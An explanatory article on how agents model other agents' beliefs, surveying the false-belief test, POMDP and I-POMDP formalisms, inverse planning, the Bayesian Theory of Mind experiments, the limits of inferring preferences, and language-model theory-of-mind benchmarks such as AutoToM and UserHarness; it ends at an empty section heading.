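# Level-1 agent models: modelling another agent's beliefs, and beliefs about beliefs

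## What it means to model another agent's mind

A level-1 model of another agent represents that agent as having its own beliefs about the world, which may be wrong, and as acting on them to pursue its goals. An agent is anything that takes in information and chooses actions, such as a person, an animal, a robot or a computer program. Psychologists use the term *theory of mind* for the general capacity to ascribe beliefs, goals and other mental states to others and to predict behaviour from them. Game theorists, logicians and computer scientists have built formal versions of the same idea, and each group numbers its levels differently.

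The usual example is a short play with two dolls. Sally puts a marble in her basket and leaves the room. While she is away, Anne moves the marble to her own box. When Sally comes back for her marble, she will look in the basket, because she believes the marble is still there. Anyone who answers "in the box" has described where the marble is and forgotten that Sally doesn't know it. To answer correctly, a person has to keep track of both where the marble is and where Sally thinks it is, and base the prediction on what Sally thinks.

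Baron-Cohen, Leslie and Frith (1985), in *Does the autistic child have a “theory of mind”?*, staged this story for 61 children, adapting an earlier puppet play by Heinz Wimmer and Josef Perner. Of the 27 children with no diagnosis, 23 said that Sally would look in her basket, as did 12 of the 14 children with Down's syndrome but only 4 of the 20 autistic children. The children with Down's syndrome served as a control group, and their success makes it hard to attribute the autistic children's answers to general learning difficulties. Researchers have since grown less sure that a missing theory of mind explains autism, partly because some autistic children pass in every study, but they still use the test as the standard check on whether someone can represent a false belief.

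A correct answer does not prove that Sally's beliefs have been modelled, though, because the rule "people look for things where they put them" also predicts the basket without referring to beliefs. Distinguishing this rule from a real model of Sally's mind requires changing what she has learned without changing what she has done. If she watches through the window as Anne moves the marble, a model of her beliefs predicts that she will look in the box, while the rule still predicts the basket.

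### Belief, goal and choice

Sally's mistake makes sense once one separates what she believes from what she wants. Most of the formal work does this with a *partially observable Markov decision process*, or POMDP, the standard model of one agent acting on uncertain beliefs about a hidden state. The version in Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi (2005), *A Framework for Sequential Planning in Multi-Agent Settings*, has six parts:

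- a set of states $S$, the ways the world might be;
- a set of actions $A$;
- a transition function $T$, which gives the probability of each next state after an action;
- a set of observations $\Omega$;
- an observation function $O$, which gives the probability of each observation in each state;
- a reward function $R$, which scores states and actions and so encodes the agent's goals.

The agent never sees the state directly. It holds a belief $b$, a probability distribution over the states, and revises it after every action $a$ and observation $o$:

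$$b'(s') = \beta \, O(o \mid s', a) \sum_{s} T(s' \mid s, a)\, b(s)$$

The sum on the right uses the old belief and the action to predict how probable each state is now. The factor $O$ then raises the probability of states in which the new observation was likely and lowers the probability of the others. The constant $\beta$ rescales the probabilities so that they add up to one. The resulting belief summarises everything useful in the agent's history, so the agent can forget the individual observations.

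In a small game, a tiger sits behind one of two doors and a prize behind the other. Opening the prize door gains 10 points and opening the tiger's door loses 100. The player can also listen for a growl, which loses 1 point and indicates the tiger's side correctly 85% of the time. Starting from even odds, one growl from the left raises the player's belief in "tiger on the left" to 85%. Opening the right door would then bring 0.85 × 10 − 0.15 × 100 = −6.5 points on average, which is worse than losing 1 point to listen again. A second growl from the left raises the belief to about 97%, and opening the right door is then worth about 6.7 points on average. At exactly 90%, the player is indifferent between opening the right door and listening, because opening it also loses 1 point on average.

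Listening earns nothing by itself. It pays only because a better belief leads to a better choice afterwards, so the value of a belief has to include the future:

$$U(b) = \max_{a} \Big[ \sum_{s} b(s) R(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{o} \Pr(o \mid a, b)\, U(b') \Big]$$

The first term is the reward the agent expects right away. The second is the value of the beliefs it may end up with, discounted by a factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1 for the delay. In a game with only one move left, the second term is zero, so listening loses exactly one point.

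Sally fits this scheme. Her states are "marble in the basket" and "marble in the box". She saw the marble go into the basket, assumes that marbles stay put, and has observed nothing since. Her belief still puts nearly all the probability on the basket, so looking there has the highest expected reward. Her reasoning is sound given what she saw. An observer who knows her observations and her goal can run the same calculation to predict her error.

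When several agents act at once, each agent's reward depends on what the others do. A *best response* is the action with the highest expected payoff given what one expects the others to do. Two people walking toward each other in a corridor will pass if each steps to their own left, but they will collide if one steps left and the other steps right. Stepping left is therefore the best response only for someone who expects the other to step left too. The expected payoff is calculated as in the tiger game, except that the calculation also needs a forecast of what the other agent will do. There are several ways to get this forecast.

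### Another agent as noise, as habit, as believer

The crudest way to handle another agent is to leave it out of the model and treat the effects of its actions as noise. An ordinary POMDP doesn't represent other agents, so their actions must go into the transition function as random changes in the world. Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi calculate the effect in the tiger game by letting each door open by itself with probability 0.1 per turn, as it might if someone else were playing. An opened door sends the tiger to a random side. After two growls from the left, the agent is only about 95% sure that the tiger is on the left, since it may have moved between growls, and the value of opening the right door falls from 6.7 points to about 4.8. That loss would be tolerable on its own, but the fixed probability is a more serious problem. If the other player becomes cautious and stops opening doors, the agent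 can't learn this, however long the game goes on.

An agent can do better by looking for patterns in what others do. Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi use the term *subintentional* for models that predict an agent's actions from past behaviour or a fixed rule, without representing its beliefs or goals. The simplest example gives every action equal probability. Fictitious play, which dates from 1951, treats the other agent's past action frequencies as its strategy. If an opponent has played "left" in seven of ten rounds, fictitious play predicts "left" next time with a probability of about 0.7. More elaborate subintentional models use a finite-state machine, in which the next action depends on an internal state that changes with each observation.

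Models like these can be very good. Albrecht and Stone (2018), in *Autonomous Agents Modelling Other Agents*, survey dozens of methods, many of this type, in fields from poker to robot soccer. They also list the assumptions behind such methods. Some methods assume that the other agent's behaviour stays fixed. Many assume that the modeller already knows which features of the past the other agent responds to, and Albrecht and Stone warn that predictions can become very unreliable when a relevant feature is missing.

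An *intentional* model ascribes beliefs, preferences and rational choice to the other agent. In Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi's formalism, such a model is called a *type*. It consists of the agent's current belief and a "frame", which specifies the agent's available actions, what it can observe, how it thinks the world works, what it values and how far ahead it looks. This is all the modeller needs to compute the agent's best action, and it predicts that the agent will take that action. If several actions are equally good, the modeller assigns them equal probability.

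The philosophical version of this idea is older than the formal one, and Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi refer back to it. In *True Believers*, the philosopher Daniel Dennett (1981) distinguishes several "stances" that one can take to predict what a thing will do. In the *physical stance*, one works from the thing's physical make-up and the laws of nature. In the *design stance*, one ignores the make-up and assumes that the thing will do what it is designed to do. Almost anyone can say when an alarm clock will ring, for example, without knowing whether it runs on a spring or a battery. In the *intentional stance*, one treats the thing as a rational agent. One works out which beliefs and then which desires it ought to have, given its place in the world and its purpose, and predicts that it will act to further those desires in the light of those beliefs.

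Dennett's main rule for working out an agent's beliefs is to attribute to it every truth that is relevant to its interests and available from its experience. This attributes slightly too many beliefs, because people forget things. It also attributes no false beliefs, which need a special history, such as an illusion, a lie or a lapse of memory. Sally's false belief has such a history, because it started out true and she has received no information since then to correct it.

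One obvious objection to the intentional stance is that we can apply it to anything. Dennett raises this himself with the example of a lectern, which could be said to believe that it stands at the centre of the civilised world and to want above all to stay there. This correctly predicts that the lectern will stay where it is, but Dennett replies that we could already predict that without attributing beliefs to it. With people, animals and chess computers, attributing beliefs yields predictions that nobody could get in any other practical way. Dennett also draws a much stronger conclusion, that being reliably predictable in this way is all there is to having beliefs. The formal work requires only the weaker claim that attributing beliefs improves predictions, which we can check case by case.

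In an example of Dennett's, Mrs Gardner answers the telephone in her kitchen. Her half of the conversation makes clear that the caller is on the way home early and is bringing the boss to dinner, and she asks the caller to pick up a bottle of wine. A stranger who overhears her can predict that within the hour a car will pull up and two people will get out, one of them carrying a bottle. Dennett compares the stranger with a Martian who can compute the path of every particle, but who needs an enormous amount of physics to make the same prediction.

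In place of the Martian, an ordinary neighbour might try to predict tonight's homecoming from a log of the caller's last two hundred. On every one of those evenings the caller arrived at half past six, alone and empty-handed, so the neighbour has no reason to expect a bottle of wine. That forecast is wrong because the caller now believes that wine is wanted at home. The caller has not yet acted on this belief, so no behaviour so far shows it, and a longer log would not help.

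Including phone calls in the log would help if Mrs Gardner has often asked for wine and the caller has usually brought it, but not on the first evening she asks for candles. The stranger needs no earlier case, and can predict what the caller will do by adding the request to the caller's beliefs and assuming an ordinary wish for a pleasant dinner. If the line goes dead before Mrs Gardner mentions wine, the stranger's model also correctly predicts that the caller will come home without a bottle, because the caller never heard the request.

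The intentional model can still be wrong, for example if the caller forgets. Dennett advises starting from perfect rationality and revising downward as circumstances require, and he concedes that the stance often fails to single out one action. In most chess positions it leaves perhaps half a dozen moves worth considering out of a much larger number of legal ones, but narrowing the options that far still helps a great deal in planning. Where behaviour is steady and the other agent's information rarely changes, the log takes less work and may do just as well.

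### How different fields count levels

If one agent can model another, the other can model it in turn, and researchers number the resulting layers. They start counting from different places, so "level 1" can refer to an agent that sees only behaviour, an agent that reasons about beliefs, or something else.

In *Learning Nested Agent Models in an Information Economy*, José Vidal and Edmund Durfee, who built trading agents for a digital library, classify agents by what they know about how others act. A 0-level agent learns which action brings the most reward in each situation and does not know that others exist. A 1-level agent knows that others exist and learns to predict their actions, but only from their past behaviour. It has no idea of their "interior", as Vidal (1996) puts it in *Agents with One-level Models*. In the terms used above, its models are subintentional. A 2-level agent models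 how others choose their actions, including what they expect everyone else to do. For instance, a 2-level seller predicts a rival's price by modelling what the rival thinks the other sellers will charge. Even a 2-level agent could not follow the story of Sally and Anne, because Vidal and Durfee assume that all agents see the same state of the world, so an agent can be wrong about what another will do but not about where the marble is.

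Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi define levels of belief in a framework they call the *interactive POMDP* (I-POMDP), whose hidden state includes models of the other agents as well as the physical world. An agent's level-0 beliefs are probabilities over physical states alone, so a level-0 agent is an ordinary POMDP agent that treats the others' actions as noise. Level-1 beliefs are probabilities over physical states and the other agent's level-0 models. Some of those models are POMDP agents with beliefs of their own, so level 1 is the first level at which an agent can represent another's beliefs. It doesn't have to, because the level-0 models also include subintentional ones, which have no beliefs, and a level-1 agent might assign all its probability to those.

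Behavioural game theorists use *level-k* theory, in which a level-0 player follows some non-strategic rule, such as choosing at random. A level-1 player best-responds to level 0, and a level-2 player best-responds to level 1. The level-1 player expects certain moves from the others but, unlike the level-2 player, does not credit them with any expectations.

Work on *depth of mentalising* starts one level lower. *Mitigating Deception in a Cognitive Hierarchy with Off-Policy Counterfactual Anomaly Detection* (Alon, Barnby and colleagues, 2024) begins its scale at −1, with agents that only react and treat others as part of the environment. A depth-0 agent assumes others are reactive in this way and infers their preferences from their actions. A depth-1 agent assumes others are at depth 0 and infers their beliefs as well as their preferences.

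Psychologists and logicians prefer to speak of *orders*. Verbrugge (2013), in *Logic in the Lab*, defines zero-order theory of mind as concerned with facts about the world, and reasoning of order $k+1$ as modelling someone's reasoning of order $k$. De Weerd, Verbrugge and Verheij (2013), in *How much does it help to know what she knows you know?*, use orders in the same sense for simulated agents. It is easy to miscount the order by one. Verbrugge's example of a second-order attribution is "Bob knows that Alice knows that he wrote a novel under pseudonym". The person making this statement is reasoning at second order, because the count includes Bob's knowledge as well as Alice's. Bob himself is thinking only about what Alice knows, which is first-order. Test questions are counted the same way, so "Where does Sally think the marble is?" is a first-order belief question and "Where does Anne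 think Sally will look?" is a second-order one.

| Literature | Lowest rung | Next rung | Rung after that | Another's beliefs first appear at |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vidal and Durfee | 0-level: no model of others | 1-level: predicts others from past behaviour | 2-level: models how others choose and what they expect | 2-level (expectations about actions only) |
| I-POMDP (Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi) | Level 0: beliefs about the physical world | Level 1: beliefs about the world and others' level-0 models | Level 2: beliefs about the world and others' models up to level 1 | Level 1 |
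| Level-k theory | Level 0: non-strategic rule | Level 1: best response to level 0 | Level 2: best response to level 1 | Level 2 |
| Depth of mentalising (Alon and colleagues) | −1: reacts, models nobody | 0: infers others' preferences | 1: infers others' beliefs too | 1 |
| Orders (Verbrugge; de Weerd and colleagues) | Zero-order: facts about the world | First-order: what another believes about those facts | Second-order: what another believes about someone's beliefs | First order |
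| Belief questions | "Where is the marble?" | First-order: "Where does Sally think it is?" | Second-order: "Where does Anne think Sally will look?" | First order |

Research on visual perspective-taking uses another pair of levels, which are about seeing rather than nesting. *Autistic Adults Show Similar Performance and Sensitivity to Social Cues* explains that level 1 means understanding what another person can see, and develops at around 18 to 24 months. Level 2 means understanding how the same thing looks to them, such as knowing that a figure I see as a 6 looks like a 9 to you, and develops at around four to five years.

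From here on, levels are numbered as in the I-POMDP. A *level-0 model* either only predicts an agent's actions or gives the agent beliefs about the physical world alone. A *level-1 agent* has beliefs about the physical world and about the level-0 models of others, including what they believe about the world. "A level-1 model of another agent" is the model that a level-1 agent holds. Someone who predicts Sally's actions by thinking about her belief is a level-1 agent who models Sally as a level-0 agent. *Nesting depth* is the number of times one agent's model is contained in another's.

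Two of the other scales don't convert cleanly, so they keep their own labels. *Level-k player* always refers to the game theorists' count. Depth of mentalising doesn't quite match the I-POMDP's levels. Beliefs first appear at 1 in both, but an agent at depth 0 already has a rudimentary model of somebody else, unlike a level-0 I-POMDP agent. The two scales match only if we treat the fixed preferences of a reactive agent as another hidden fact about the environment.

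### General definitions from 2026

All of these schemes define a particular kind of modeller. Two works from 2026 try to say in general what the task is.

*A Formal Definition and Meta-model for a Machine Theory of Mind* (Cuzzolin, 2026) defines machine theory of mind as a two-stage learning problem. First, a process $f$ produces a model $m$ of an agent or class of agents. Then, given a description of the situation, $m$ returns a set of "insights" about the agent, such as what it will do next, what it intends, what it feels, or why it just grimaced. The process $f$ changes as the observer gains experience.

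This seems close to Albrecht and Stone's definition from eight years earlier, which described an agent model as a function from the history of an interaction to a prediction of some property of interest. Cuzzolin adds the process that produces and keeps revising such models, and lists eight principles the process should follow. Some of these require abilities that most existing systems lack. The observer should keep learning throughout its life. When it meets an unfamiliar agent, it should first simulate that agent with its own reasoning, then form hypotheses and test them. It should also seek evidence when it is unsure, as a person might ask a friend who is tapping nervously on the table whether something is wrong. Other principles require nested beliefs and an explicit treatment of uncertainty.

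The definition relies mainly on the principles. By itself, the formula would also cover the neighbour's log of homecomings, which takes a person and a situation and returns a likely next action. Cuzzolin wants to exclude pattern-matchers, arguing that they cannot explain the behaviour they predict, but excludes them in the surrounding argument rather than in the formula. The formula is a deliberately broad definition of the field, and it doesn't specify what a belief is or where one comes from.

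Gurney and Marsella (2026) address that second question in *The Theory of Mind Utility*. They argue that formal accounts generally take beliefs as given, when the main task is to reconstruct them from what a person has encountered, in what order, from whom, and how believable the source was. In their example, a bag of popcorn is labelled "chocolate". Sam, who cannot see inside, reads the label and believes the bag holds chocolate. If a trusted friend told her beforehand that it holds popcorn and to ignore the label, she believes the friend, even though she read the label last.

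The criticism of earlier accounts is somewhat too broad, because a modeller in an I-POMDP does work out what the other agent has probably observed and how its belief changed as a result. But an I-POMDP doesn't represent trust in a source separately, and Gurney and Marsella do. They represent the situation as a graph whose links record who has been in contact with what, how clearly the modeller can see each link, and how reliable each has proved in the past. The graph also distinguishes a false belief from an absent one. If Sam has read the bag's misleading label, a link runs from her to "chocolate", but if she has never come across the bag, there is no link because she has no belief about it.

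Gurney and Marsella's procedure infers a belief from behaviour by proposing one candidate at a time and giving it a fit score $f_j$ between 0 and 1 for how well it accounts for what the person did. Confidence $C$ builds up over the candidates tried so far, and the search stops once $C$ passes a threshold or the modeller reaches its limit. Their reference version computes confidence as $C = 1 - \prod_j (1 - f_j)$, so two candidates that each score 0.5 give a confidence of 0.75. As they acknowledge, a high $C$ therefore means that the behaviour makes sense under some belief, not that the best candidate is the true one. They supply a working program to show that the definitions are consistent with one another, not that people reason this way. They do not specify how to calculate the fit score, so anyone using the scheme still needs a rule for how strongly an action supports one belief over another.

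## Inferring beliefs and goals from behaviour

*Inverse planning* is a method of inferring an agent's beliefs and goals by working out which ones would make its actions sensible. The observer starts with a forward model, which gives the probability of each action for an agent with given beliefs and goals, and then uses Bayes' rule to infer the beliefs and goals from the action. Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009) proposed this as an account of how people understand one another's actions in *Action understanding as inverse planning*. Their early models inferred goals and assumed that the agent knows the true state of the world, and later models added beliefs.

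### A walk to a closed shop

The simplest forward model has the agent always take its best action. But then a single odd step gives the true explanation a probability of zero, and no later evidence can bring it back. The usual remedy is *Boltzmann-rational* choice, in which better actions are more likely but no action is impossible:

$$P(a \mid b, g) = \frac{e^{\beta Q(a;\, b, g)}}{\sum_{a'} e^{\beta Q(a';\, b, g)}}$$

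$Q(a; b, g)$ is the value that an agent with belief $b$ and goal $g$ would expect from action $a$, including its later consequences. $\beta$ (unrelated to the rescaling constant in the POMDP update) sets how reliably the agent picks the better action. At $\beta = 0$ the agent chooses at random, and at a very large $\beta$ it almost always picks the better one.

Suppose someone walks towards shop A, which is closed today. The observer considers two goals, shopping at A or at B, and two beliefs, that A is open or that it is closed. That makes four pairs, and the observer gives each a prior probability of 0.25. Only a person who wants A and thinks it is open has a good reason to walk there. If the walk is worth about 2.2 points more to that person than the alternative, and $\beta = 1$, the formula gives it a probability of 0.9, because $e^{2.2}$ is about 9. For the other three pairs the walk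 is worth 2.2 points less than the alternative, so its probability is 0.1. Bayes' rule multiplies each prior by the probability of the walk and rescales the results to add up to one:

$$P(b, g \mid a) \propto P(a \mid b, g)\, P(b, g)$$

| Goal | Belief about A | Prior | Probability of the walk | Prior × probability | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | open | 0.25 | 0.9 | 0.225 | 0.75 |
| A | closed | 0.25 | 0.1 | 0.025 | 0.083 |
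| B | open | 0.25 | 0.1 | 0.025 | 0.083 |
| B | closed | 0.25 | 0.1 | 0.025 | 0.083 |

Adding the two rows with goal A gives a probability of 0.83 that the person wants A. The probability that the person wrongly thinks A is open is also 0.83. The observer has learned something about both a goal and a false belief from one action.

An observer who assumes that the person knows A is closed considers only the two "closed" rows. In these rows, the walk has a probability of 0.1 whichever shop the person wants. It therefore carries no information about the goal, and the posterior for "wants A" stays at 0.5.

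Longer sequences work the same way, with each posterior serving as the next prior. Suppose the person reads the "closed" sign and must choose between going home and going on to B. Someone who wanted A goes home with probability 0.9, and someone who wanted B goes on to B with the same probability. If the person goes home, the probability of "wanted A" rises from 0.83 to 0.98. If the person goes on to B, it falls to 0.36, which suggests that the first walk may have been a mistake.

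The observer learns less from any action when $\beta$ is lower, because a lower $\beta$ means the observer assumes the person acts less reliably. Halving $\beta$ changes the probabilities of the first walk from 0.9 and 0.1 to 0.75 and 0.25, and the probability that the person wants A then reaches only 0.67.

### The food-truck experiments

*Bayesian Theory of Mind* (Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum, 2011) tested whether people's judgements follow this kind of calculation. Participants watched an animated student leave an office to find lunch. Three food trucks (Korean, Lebanese and Mexican) visit the campus, which has only two parking spots. In one scenario the student can see the Korean truck in the near spot but walks past it and around a building, finds the Lebanese truck in the far spot, and goes back to the Korean one. Participants judged that the student liked Mexican food best and had expected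 to find the Mexican truck, although that truck never appears. Walking past the Korean truck makes sense only if the student hoped to find food they liked better, and they turned back on finding the Lebanese truck, so they must have been hoping for Mexican.

Baker, Jara-Ettinger and colleagues (2017), in *Rational quantitative attribution of beliefs, desires and percepts in human mentalizing*, write the calculation for a single action as a product of four factors:

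$$\Pr(B, D, P, S \mid A) \propto \Pr(A \mid B_1, D)\; \Pr(B_1 \mid P, B_0)\; \Pr(P \mid S)\; \Pr(B_0, D, S)$$

The last factor is the observer's prior over the student's initial belief $B_0$, the student's desires $D$ and the situation $S$. $\Pr(P \mid S)$ gives what the student sees, which depends on the line of sight from the student's position. $\Pr(B_1 \mid P, B_0)$ updates the old belief to a new one, $B_1$, given what the student saw. $\Pr(A \mid B_1, D)$ is the Boltzmann-rational choice of action, with a small penalty for every step. On the left, $B$ stands for both $B_0$ and $B_1$. Baker and colleagues note that, in the I-POMDP numbering, the observer holds a level-1 model of a level-0 agent.

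In the first experiment, 16 participants rated how much the student liked each truck and what the student had initially expected to find in the far spot. The researchers varied the buildings, the starting point, the path and the trucks present, and analysed 73 scenarios.

The second experiment reversed the task. The 176 participants knew that the agent preferred food cart A to B and B to C, but had to infer the carts' locations from the agent's path. Carts A and B could also be closed. In one trial, the agent looks at the north spot, goes to check the west spot, then returns north to eat. Participants overwhelmingly concluded that B was in the north, A in the west and C in the east. The agent left the north spot to look for something better, so A wasn't open there. It then turned back without checking the east, so it must have found A closed in the west.

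The researchers compared their model, BToM, with three simpler ones. TrueBelief gives the agent full knowledge of the world. NoCost removes the penalty for walking. MotionHeuristic maps movements towards or away from each spot directly onto ratings, without modelling mental states, using weights fitted to the participants' answers. The table shows how closely each model's predictions correlated with people's average judgements on scenarios not used for fitting.

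| Model | Desires (experiment 1) | Beliefs (experiment 1) | Cart locations (experiment 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| BToM | 0.91 | 0.78 | 0.91 |
| TrueBelief | 0.72 | −0.02 | 0.63 |
| NoCost | 0.75 | 0.10 | 0.46 |
| MotionHeuristic | 0.62 | 0.77 | 0.61 |

A rule that does not represent beliefs predicted people's belief judgements as well as BToM did, scoring 0.77. Baker and colleagues reply that the rule's predictions fall into two clusters with little variation within each, and that it does worst of all on desires. The rule also needed 10 fitted weights for the first experiment and a new set of 48 for the second, whereas BToM needed little more than a new value of $\beta$. Since the two do equally well on beliefs, the better argument for BToM is that one small model handles all three kinds of judgement.

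The 0.91 correlation for desires also rests on less evidence than 73 scenarios might suggest. The scenarios fall into seven types, such as "goes straight to the near truck" or "checks the far spot and comes back". Once the researchers controlled for type, BToM's predictions for individual scenarios no longer correlated with desire ratings. Belief ratings did vary with the finer geometry of scenarios within a type, and BToM captured part of that variation.

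The first experiment probably uses the same data as the 2011 experiment rather than replicating it, since both papers describe 78 scenarios in all and 17 participants, six women and eleven men, with one man excluded. The 2011 paper reported correlations of 0.90 for desires and 0.76 for beliefs on 54 scenarios.

All these numbers measure agreement with human observers. Nobody could check whether the observers were right, because the student on the screen was a moving marker without any real beliefs. Baker and colleagues suggest that people may plan quite efficiently when walking towards food, which would make such inferences accurate there, but that observers may also assume efficient planning in areas where people plan badly.

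### Many minds fit the same behaviour

In an example from the 2011 paper by Baker and colleagues, Harold walks to the campus library on a Sunday morning and finds it locked. He may have wanted a book and thought the library was open, or he may have been almost sure it was closed but needed the book badly enough to go anyway. A 90% chance of getting a book worth 20 points and a 10% chance of getting one worth 180 both have an expected value of 18 points. A Boltzmann-rational Harold is therefore equally likely to make the trip in either case, so an observer who sees only the walk can't tell which explanation is right.

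Harold may also be irrational, which makes the problem much worse. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) describes a person by a reward function $R$ and a *planner* $p$ that turns any reward function into a policy (a rule that gives an action for every state). The planner contains all of the person's rationality and biases, including the effects of false beliefs. The observer knows only the policy $\pi$, and a pair $(p, R)$ is compatible with it if $p(R) = \pi$.

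Armstrong and Mindermann's first theorem is that for every policy $\pi$ and every reward function $R$, there is a planner $p$ with $p(R) = \pi$. To prove it, they choose the planner that outputs $\pi$ whatever reward function it receives. So if we don't know the planner, we can't rule out any goal by observing behaviour. This matters for a machine that tries to serve someone's goals after watching them. Using an earlier result, they show that whatever policy the machine follows, its loss would be at least half the worst possible loss under some reward function it can't exclude.

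Results like this are common in learning theory, and the standard way around them is Occam's razor: prefer the simplest explanation that fits. The surprising part of the paper is that this fails here. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the planner and the reward function. Applied to our shopper, three very simple explanations are:

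- the shopper wants nothing and walks to A regardless;
- the shopper wants, at every moment, to do exactly what they are doing, and does it;
- the shopper hates everything they do and always picks the most hated action.

Running any compatible planner on its reward function yields $\pi$, so every compatible pair contains the information in $\pi$. Each of these three explanations needs only $\pi$ and a few extra lines of code, so no other compatible pair can be much shorter. Every compatible pair $(p, R)$ also has a mirror image, $(-p, -R)$, which reverses all the person's desires and also reverses how they act on them. The two pairs are almost the same length, so simplicity can't distinguish what a person wants from the exact opposite.

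The proofs make the mild assumption that operations such as "take the negative" are short in the programming language used. Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture, with supporting arguments, that the explanation we would find reasonable is considerably longer than the silly ones, because it has to specify every bias and its size. For instance, it would have to include the fact that irrelevant numbers seem to sway what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. The mirror-image result does not depend on this conjecture.

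Armstrong and Mindermann propose that the observer add assumptions about what people want or how they plan, which they call *normative assumptions* because observation can't supply them. People evidently do this already. We often agree about what others want and when they are being irrational, and since the theorem applies to human observers too, we must share assumptions that we did not get from watching behaviour. BToM makes many such assumptions. It requires $\beta$ to be positive, which excludes the perverse shopper, and it lets beliefs change only through what the agent can see, which narrows the possible explanations much further.

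Inference can fail when an assumption about the agent is systematically wrong. The Boltzmann-rational model treats mistakes as independent, but people's mistakes often aren't. Suppose everyone knows that both shops are open, and a person who wants B turns towards A three mornings in a row out of habit. An observer using the Boltzmann-rational model multiplies the odds in favour of "wants A" by nine each morning, reaching 729 to 1 for the wrong answer after three. An observer with a model of habits would have done better, but would first have to learn that model or be given it.

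Another reply is to watch people in more varied situations. This works well for agents that always act optimally. Observing them in enough different environments reveals their reward function, apart from harmless changes of scale. The theorem still holds even so, because it already assumes the observer knows what the person would do in every state. But once an observer has made reasonable assumptions, varied situations provide most of the evidence for telling beliefs from desires. If Harold turns up at midnight on a Saturday, he can hardly expect the library to be open, and desperation becomes more plausible. If he is carrying a book due back tomorrow, he is probably heading for the drop box.

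What people say is often the most direct evidence of their beliefs and goals. In an example from *MuMA-ToM* (Shi, Ye et al., 2025), Alice puts away a book that was lying on Bob's desk. She may be tidying up for him or hiding it from him. If we have already heard Bob ask her where the book is, she is much more likely to be hiding it. But speech is also an action, and it depends on the speaker's beliefs and goals. In another scenario, John asks Mary where the beer is, she tells him it is on the coffee table, and he finds it there. Mary may have been trying to help him, or she may have tried to mislead him but been wrong about where the beer was. To get a definite answer, Shi and colleagues have to tell the reader which she intended. Taking people at their word means assuming they are sincere, which is usually a good assumption. Human feedback on an AI system's work is similarly hard to interpret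 when the person giving it has seen only part of what happened.

### Models that a machine builds for itself

BToM's designers chose by hand which trucks, beliefs and desires to include. In *Theories of Mind as Domain-Specific Languages of Thought*, Chandra, Ragan-Kelley and colleagues (2026) observe that every probabilistic model in this tradition describes one agent at one task, and that none is a model of theory of mind itself. They propose a programming language called memo as the missing general theory. Its basic words include "knows", "wants", "thinks" and "chooses". A researcher still has to write the program for each situation, combining these words to model any number of agents and levels. Facts such as "people can't walk through walls" are not part of the language, and each program brings in the ones it needs.

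Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *AutoToM*, hand that job to a language model. Their system, also called AutoToM, receives a story and a question about someone's mind, and proceeds as follows:

1. The language model extracts the observable facts (states, actions and remarks) and puts them in order of time.
2. It proposes a minimal set of hidden variables, such as a belief and an observation, and looks only at the last moment of the story.
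3. It suggests a few possible values for each hidden variable, and the system discards the implausible ones.
4. It estimates each probability that the calculation needs, for example how likely an action is given a belief and a goal.
5. Bayes' rule combines these estimates into a probability for each answer.

The system then scores the set of variables $M$ it used to answer question $q$:

$$U(M, q) = -H\big(P(q \mid X)\big) - \alpha |M|$$

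$X$ is the set of observed facts. $H$ is the entropy of the answer probabilities, which is high when they are nearly even and zero when one answer is certain. $|M|$ is the number of hidden variables, and $\alpha$ is a small penalty for each one. If the score is too low, AutoToM adds the variable that would raise the score most. If no variable helps enough, it goes one step further back in the story.

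In one test story, a florist named Kavya sees that her roses are fresh. A monkey then damages them without her knowing, and she starts to arrange a bouquet. AutoToM's first model includes her possible observations and beliefs but not her actions, and it gives a probability of 0.50 that she thinks the roses are fresh. The entropy is 0.693 and the penalty is 0.04, so the score is −0.733, below the threshold of −0.693. The system therefore adds her goal and her action, which help to identify her belief because using the roses for a customer's bouquet makes sense only if she thinks they are fresh.

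This stopping rule improves on Gurney and Marsella's confidence score because entropy falls only when one answer becomes more probable than the others, whereas two mediocre candidates can together raise the confidence score. But if the language model assigns a high probability to a wrong answer, the search stops early with that answer. Zhang and colleagues report that the model's probability estimates do go wrong when several hypotheses are similar, and that the system sometimes misses a relevant variable.

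The tests of AutoToM used five sets of questions. ToMi and Hi-ToM use stories like Sally's, though Hi-ToM nests beliefs more deeply. BigToM has short everyday stories like Kavya's, and MMToM-QA and MuMA-ToM describe people moving around a home. AutoToM averaged 80.9% correct, while GPT-4o, the language model inside it, averaged 63.4% on its own. When people specified the variables by hand instead of leaving the choice to AutoToM, its average rose only to 82.7%. Considering the whole story from the start took more computation and was less accurate than adding earlier moments as needed.

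In *UserHarness*, Qian, Liu and Ji (2026) report a later average of 82.4% for AutoToM, which includes a better result on MMToM-QA. Their own system, also called UserHarness, reaches 95.9% with a Claude Opus model. It keeps the order of the forward model, from the world to what a person observes, then to what they believe and do. It replaces the probabilities with explicit rules, such as "a change that someone did not observe leaves their belief as it was", and rejects any answer that would require the person to know something they never learned. The language model translates the story and checks the reasoning, but it has limited freedom to overrule the rules. Accuracy fell when models could overrule them at will.

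They also ran the rules without a language model. The table gives the percentage of correct answers, with the open model Qwen3-32B in the last column.

| Questions | GPT-4o alone | AutoToM (2025) | UserHarness, rules only | UserHarness with Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ToMi | 77.0 | 88.3 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| BigToM | 82.4 | 86.9 | 6.8 | 95.4 |
| MMToM-QA | 44.0 | 75.5 | 91.3 | 98.0 |
| MuMA-ToM | 63.6 | 81.4 | 93.7 | 95.8 |
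| Hi-ToM | 50.0 | 72.5 | 86.4 | 87.1 |
| Average | 63.4 | 80.9 | 75.6 | 95.3 |

On four of the five sets, the bare rules beat AutoToM. Qian and colleagues had refined those rules on the test stories, though without seeing the answers, so the rules could exploit regularities in how the stories were written. They conclude that some of these benchmarks may overestimate how well language models themselves reason about beliefs. The benchmarks also leave out problems like Harold's walk, where several answers remain possible and choosing among them requires probabilities and assumptions about Harold. Shi and colleagues, for example, made sure that one option in every MuMA-ToM question was clearly the most likely, and rules that eliminate impossible answers can do very well on such questions.

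## Learning from people who see only part of what happened

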